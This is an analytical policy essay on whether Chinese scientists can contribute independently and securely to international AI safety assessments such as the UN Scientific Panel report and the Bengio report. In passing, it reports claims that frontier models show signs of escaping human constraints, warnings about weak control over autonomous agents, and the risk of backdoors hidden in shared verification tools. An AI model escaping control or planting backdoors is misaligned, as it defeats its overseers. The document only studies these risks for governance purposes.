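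Official language has since moved closer to the scholars'. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, held a study session on AI whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay later published in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay isn't policy, but the scholars spoke first, so they were evidently not repeating an official line.

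They may still have been speaking within limits. Human extinction is a fairly safe subject for a Chinese scientist, because discussing it doesn't require blaming anyone in Beijing. Some of their other arguments suit the government quite well. For example, Zeng, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and others argued in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020) that misunderstandings between cultures, relative to fundamental disagreements, damage trust more than people often suppose. That argument could still be right. A scientist's comments on censorship or surveillance in China would show more clearly how independent he or she is.

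### Signs of pressure in the UN Panel's report

The UN Panel's 2026 report, which Song Haitao and Wang helped write, offers a partial test of their independence from the government. It contains two warnings that Beijing might seem likely to resist: that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture", and that reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous systems are lacking.

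Both warnings are less awkward for China than they look. Later in the report, the members discuss the risk of authoritarianism again and cite two works about the power of technology companies, one by the Belgian member Mark Coeckelbergh. *Qiushi* has since printed the same warning about control over AI agents.

Open-weight models are a better test of independence, because Chinese companies are leading developers of them. In her article announcing CnAISDA, Fu answered Bengio's warnings about such models by arguing that openness makes problems easier to detect, even if it also makes misuse easier. The UN Panel's members praise the benefits of open models and the "highly competitive" Chinese ones, but they also say that developers can do almost nothing to prevent misuse. So a report with two Chinese authors included a finding that hurts an important Chinese industry.

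The most sensitive passage is about state media. The members cite a study of 37 countries, Waight, Yang, Yuan and colleagues' *State media control influences large language models* (2026), as evidence that government control of the media may affect AI models through their training data. Waight and colleagues found that commercial models answer the same questions about China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. They also used a case study of China's media to work out how the influence occurs. The UN Panel's summary mentions none of this and names no country.

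That omission need not be a sign of Chinese influence, since the members are just as discreet about the United States. They describe faked telephone calls in the voice of "a sitting Head of State" without naming President Biden, and their passage on mass surveillance names no government. They name both countries freely when discussing computing power, so they may have preferred not to name governments in connection with misconduct.

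The published text can't settle the question, because successful pressure might not show in it. If a member had talked colleagues out of a paragraph on Chinese censorship, or had been too nervous to propose one, the report would look the same. Detecting this would take earlier drafts, meeting records or a member willing to describe what happened.

Omissions can have other causes too. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the report plays down some issues because of Bengio's outlook. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, note that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some prominent members. They also complain that the report discusses existing regulation too little, including China's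 binding rules on algorithms and generative AI. If the Chinese government had been steering the text, it would presumably have wanted those rules included.

### The study of COVID-19's origins

The strongest precedent for the worry comes from public health, where, by one participant's account, national pressure changed a scientific report. In early 2021 a team convened by the World Health Organization (WHO), with 17 Chinese experts and 17 from elsewhere, studied the origins of COVID-19 in Wuhan. Its report called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international side, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had at first wanted no mention of a laboratory, and had accepted one on condition that the report recommended no specific studies of that hypothesis.

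But the lack of data did more damage than the negotiation over wording. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said the team had asked for raw data on 174 early cases and received only a summary. The WHO's director-general acknowledged the difficulty of getting data on the day the report came out, and fourteen governments complained that the experts had lacked complete, original data and samples. An advisory group that the WHO set up afterwards reported in June 2025 that China had still not provided hundreds of viral sequences from early patients or the information it had requested about laboratories in Wuhan. Without the 17 Chinese signatories, the 2021 report would have been worded more freely, but the team would still have lacked the patient records.

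The AI assessments are less exposed to this problem because their authors mostly review published research, which no government can withhold. The assessments would become more exposed if they relied on unpublished test results from Chinese companies. The same would be true of results from American companies, which are no more open to a UN panel than Chinese ones.

### Would the rules catch it?

Under the Bengio report's 2024 rules, a government's nominee can comment and dissent but can't block a finding. The UN Panel relies more on each member's promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, though UN regulations on experts' conduct also apply. The promise gives a scientist a reason to refuse an instruction, but it does little to prevent self-censorship, and the UN can't protect a scientist's career in China.

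A case from Romania shows how weak the legal protection for UN experts can be. In the 1980s the Romanian government stopped Dumitru Mazilu, an expert preparing a UN report on human rights and youth, from travelling to Geneva to present it. The International Court of Justice advised in December 1989 that the protection applied to him even against his own country, but by then he had been unable to travel for years. The regime fell within days, so nobody found out whether it would have complied.

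UN Panel members must disclose their interests, but the UN hasn't published the declarations. Tucker and colleagues compare this with other bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable public database, the WHO discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the UN's climate panel (IPCC) keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. Published declarations would probably reveal a post like Wang's at the World Internet Conference, but not a telephone call from an official.

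The UN Panel also has no published rule for handling disagreement. Its members report a broad consensus without saying where they differed. Tucker and colleagues want it to explain what counts as consensus, set out competing views and publish summaries of its meetings. They stress that these gaps are not evidence that anyone has captured the Panel. A published procedure for dissent would still help, because other members could openly outvote someone who was under pressure, and a member who resisted could point to the record.

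The IPCC formally manages state influence by having governments approve its summaries line by line while scientists keep control of the much longer full reports. At a 2014 meeting in Berlin, governments cut from a summary the figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. David Victor, who helped write the full report, complained publicly about the deletions. The figures stayed in that report, so anyone could compare the two documents and see what governments had removed. The UN Panel keeps governments away from its text, which should reduce interference, but readers have no second document to compare it with.

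This was a compromise. Tony Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the developing countries' bloc, with which China usually aligns itself, wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and to give the Panel some administrative guidance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The founding resolution left the working rules to the Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs.

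### Other members' governments and employers

Some members from other countries also have powerful institutions behind them. Ukraine objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, who has worked on AI regulation at the state-controlled bank Sberbank. The UN Panel's report mentions Sberbank's GigaChat model and lists the bank's AI Journey conference alongside the Bletchley and Seoul summits as a place for dialogue. These mentions don't prove that Moscow gave instructions, since members naturally draw on what they know, and several cite their own research.

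Oweke reports that four of the forty members work mainly for large American technology companies, and that employees have accused some of these companies of suppressing unfavourable research. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* identifies Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. Their employers sell the products under assessment, a more direct conflict of interest than any on the public record for Song.

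The Panel's funders are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN hasn't published the amounts or any conditions attached to the funding. China isn't a funder, so any influence Beijing has over the Panel doesn't come from paying for it.

These comparisons show that China is not a unique case, but the conflicts are not equal. A researcher who falls out with Google can leave and criticise the company from another job, while a Chinese scientist who falls out with the Party may lose the chance to work or travel, and can't easily change governments. That is a reason to check passages on subjects Beijing cares about, such as censorship and surveillance, more carefully and to have authors from several countries write them. It is a weaker reason to keep Chinese scientists out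 of chapters on cyberattacks or loss of control, where their government's stated concerns are close to everyone else's.

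## What security risks does their participation carry?

A scientist who judges evidence honestly could still pose a security risk if working on an assessment gave China something it couldn't otherwise get. Critics fear that knowledge about AI safety also makes AI more capable, that confidential information will leak, and that contacts between contributors will help Chinese intelligence services recruit or spy. They often treat these fears as one, but each depends on different things happening.

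### Capabilities, leaks and recruitment

Some methods for making AI safer also make it more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Taking part in an assessment could help Chinese developers build more capable AI only if the assessment explained such a method in usable detail, the developers didn't already know it, and Chinese contributors learned more than the published text contains. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Both assessments are free to download, so excluding Chinese scientists would at most delay a Chinese company's access to the text until publication.

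Information can leak only if contributors see something outsiders don't and one of them passes it on, willingly or under pressure. Chinese scientists may be less free than others to refuse a request from their government. But they can pass on only what they have seen, so the size of this risk depends mostly on what contributors see during an assessment.

An intelligence service could use an assessment to recruit a contributor who knows secrets from another job, even if the assessment itself contains none. A colleague would have to tell the service about that person, who would then have to agree to help. The UN Panel brings together people who might interest a spy, as employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft sit on it with Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. There is no public evidence that any member has helped an intelligence service, but over months of meetings a member could learn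 which colleagues are discontented or short of money, something they couldn't learn from published papers.

Intelligence services have easier ways to find such people, though. In October 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. An employee carried out perhaps the best-known theft of American AI secrets. Linwei Ding copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres while working there as an engineer, and a San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026.

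Ordinary research also creates far more contact than the assessments do. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries, and China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. A handful of Chinese contributors adds little to this contact. The organisers could reduce the remaining risk by briefing contributors on suspicious approaches and asking them to report any.

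### American objections

American security agencies and legislators have mostly objected to Chinese companies' conduct and to joint laboratory research, not to scientific assessments. The most detailed recent accusation is in an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September 2026. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models through distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers.

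The agencies say that since late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They say the companies get around regional bans through resellers known as "transfer stations" and share premium subscriptions among teams of developers. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to its scale here and to the breach of American companies' terms of use. Some of their dates are inconsistent. For example, they list GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025. Such inconsistencies are a reason to be cautious about the details, but not to dismiss the whole accusation.

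The next day, China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, also said she hadn't read the reports, according to the state-run Global Times (2026, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM*). The commerce ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Global Times). The ministry's argument is a fair defence of distillation in general, but it doesn't address the charge about resellers.

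The accusation could damage trust in Chinese contributors, since Z.AI, formerly Zhipu.ai, reviewed the 2025 edition of the Bengio report, and Wang built his reputation at Alibaba. But a company needs only access to an American model to do what the agencies describe, so excluding Chinese scientists from assessments wouldn't stop it.

Congress has focused on joint research. In September 2025 the House select committee on China reported that researchers with Pentagon funding had published about 1,400 papers with Chinese partners in two years, over half of them involving organisations tied to China's defence industry. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, proposed the SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had recently collaborated with partners tied to China or other adversaries. The House added it to that year's defence bill, but the final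 version left it out. Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, would ban Americans from AI research and development with Chinese organisations.

Both bills are about research in general, but they might have affected the assessments by accident. Moolenaar's bill counted co-authorship as collaboration, so an American professor might have put a grant at risk by writing a chapter with someone in Beijing.

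In February 2026, the American delegate accused the UN of exceeding its mandate but didn't warn that Chinese members would steal or leak anything. According to the UN's account of the debate, the delegate mentioned technologies that will determine "economic and strategic competition" to argue against UN regulation.

### Rating the risks of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of technical safety research rival countries can safely share. They start from Cold War precedents. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both sides wanted to avoid an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

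The paper considers four risks. Cooperation might advance the most capable AI in the world, help a rival improve relative to the leader, or expose secrets about other strategic technology, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure. It might also give a rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The authors then consider these risks in four areas of work. Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Protocols are agreed procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means shared computers and research software, and evaluations are tests of what models can do.

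| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps a rival improve | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

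Cooperation on verification carries fairly little security risk because it mostly confirms what a developer has already said. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems, and a rival who helped build a verification tool might secretly add a way to cheat it. One suggested safeguard against such cheating is to develop the tools in public and pay outsiders to find flaws. Cooperation on infrastructure is riskier because computers meant for safety research can also train dangerous models.

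Evaluations are risky partly because testers look for ways to get the best performance from a model, and those methods may also help developers. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, is useful in testing and also improves its answers on many tasks. Tests of a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks may also draw on secret expertise, unlike most tests for bias or false statements.

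Bucknall and colleagues place the Bengio report under protocols, along with the UN panel, then only a proposal. Protocols are the only area they rate as minimal for every risk. They worry that governments might co-opt such reports to advance national interests, which is a concern about influence rather than secrets.

The ratings are the authors' judgements. The authors didn't count past leaks or measure how much any collaboration had helped a rival, and they don't define where "minimal" ends and "moderate" begins. Several of the low ratings depend on the partners avoiding sensitive subjects, so they may not apply to a careless project. The authors say their list of risks may be incomplete, and it doesn't cover recruitment. They also leave the specific benefits of cooperation in each area for later work.

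The authors aren't detached, either. They include Bengio and Saad Siddiqui, a joint first author who works for the Safe AI Forum, which supports the International Dialogues on AI Safety. But they give a reason for every rating, so a sceptic can dispute specific steps in their reasoning. Their low rating for protocols seems right for a literature review, whose authors don't have to handle anyone's models or computers.

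### A chapter on cyberattacks

Assessment writers drafting a chapter on how AI helps attackers break into computers might want a published test score, a company's unpublished test result, or the technical details of an attack.

A Chinese contributor learns no secrets from published test scores, because anyone can look them up. For example, the UN Panel's preliminary report uses results from CyberGym, a test in which an AI agent has to reproduce known flaws in real software across 1,507 tasks. Preview versions of the leading models of 2026 succeeded 83.1 per cent of the time, against 22.6 per cent for models a year earlier. Contributors can still add a good deal by discussing what these scores mean, because reproducing a known flaw is not the same as finding a new one or breaking into a well-defended network.

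Suppose a company has tested an unreleased model against a replica of a bank's network and kept the result to itself. The writers would find the result valuable, since the newest models have the least published evidence. But sharing it would reveal to competitors how far ahead the company is, and a full description of the test might show them how to get similar performance from their own models.

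Both assessments synthesise existing research, so neither currently needs that result. The UK government's 2024 rules also require the Bengio report to be transparent about its sources, which would be hard if it relied on a secret test. Without the result, though, both assessments may be out of date about the most capable models, whoever writes them.

Government institutes can reduce the security risk by testing models themselves and publishing a summary. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the Bengio report, cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that models can complete apprentice-level cyber tasks 50 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent in early 2024. Such figures show governments how fast the danger is growing without revealing methods an attacker could use.

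The technical details of an attack, such as working code for exploiting an unrepaired flaw, would be the most dangerous to share and the least useful to the chapter. The UN Panel's members wrote that a model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which let an attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets. They didn't print the packets, but ministers can understand from the general description that AI now finds flaws that people missed for decades. Writers should leave out the technical details even if all their colleagues are from allied countries, because criminals would also be able to read the published chapter.

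The chapter therefore needs only the published evidence, which Chinese contributors can already see. Small leaks are still possible if a company reviewer reveals something confidential while correcting a draft, or an outside expert does so while advising the UN Panel. To reduce this risk, the Bengio report's Secretariat could pass on corrections without the confidential reasons for them. The UN Panel writes its own working rules, so it could tell its advisers not to show members anything the members can't cite.

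The risk would be much greater if either body began sharing companies' confidential test results with contributors. A British or Brazilian professor could leak those too, so access should depend on whether a person needs the material and can protect it. Most contributors from any country would probably not qualify. The Chinese government's power over Chinese contributors creates an additional risk, so it would be reasonable to deny them access to American companies' most sensitive results while keeping them in every other role.

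### Singapore's approach

Singapore has tried to get Chinese and American researchers to agree on safety work they can share with little disadvantage to either side. On 26 April 2025, its government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the research that the participants broadly agreed was needed.

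Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University helped plan the work. Other Chinese contributors came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but none came from a large Chinese AI company. The American side included researchers from universities, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Euronews (2025) wrote that "leaders" from countries including the United States and China attended, which makes the event sound more official than it was. The list of contributors includes no American federal agency, and the contributors gave their views as individuals.

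The planning committee based its first draft on the Bengio report and on research agendas from companies, governments and academics. It sent the draft to everyone attending and revised it over several rounds. The final version covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release, but not policy.

Within that agenda, Song and colleagues identify "areas of mutual interest", research that developers would want to share even with competitors. They compare these developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information because neither benefits when aircraft crash. Their examples include some verification methods, risk management standards, and thresholds at which a model becomes too dangerous. They cite Bucknall and colleagues for the idea, and Bengio worked on both papers, so the Consensus applies the earlier argument more than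 it independently supports it.

Singapore was a plausible host because it gets on well with both China and the West. Max Tegmark of MIT, who helped organise the meeting, made this point in Wancore's *Singapore's vision for AI safety bridges the US-China divide*. He added that Singapore doesn't expect to build human-level AI itself, so it has a strong interest in getting the countries that might build it to talk. Singapore also had some practical experience, having run a challenge to test advanced models for Asian languages and values, with China, India, Japan and South Korea among the countries involved, according to *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

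Chinese companies joined at the second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. One of its three lead writers, Oskar Galeev, works for Concordia AI in Beijing. Chinese institutions therefore have a larger role in the Consensus than in the 2026 Bengio report. The list again includes no American federal agencies.

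The 2026 participants added a fourth research area, which covers society's ability to withstand failures and misuse. They also added a companion report on AI agents, for which leading developers described how they manage the risks of systems that act on their own. The ten resulting principles include giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. Companies can share this kind of practical advice without revealing how they train their models.

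Some of the other priorities would be harder to pursue together. The 2026 list includes tougher tests of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and experiments in which researchers deliberately retrain open models to do harm. Bucknall and colleagues would class this work as evaluations, which they think carry a moderate risk of exposing secrets. They distinguish collaboration, in which the parties do the work jointly, from coordination, in which they agree on a goal and pursue it separately. For the most sensitive tests, American and Chinese researchers could coordinate by agreeing on what to measure, running the tests in their own countries, and publishing only the results that are safe to share.
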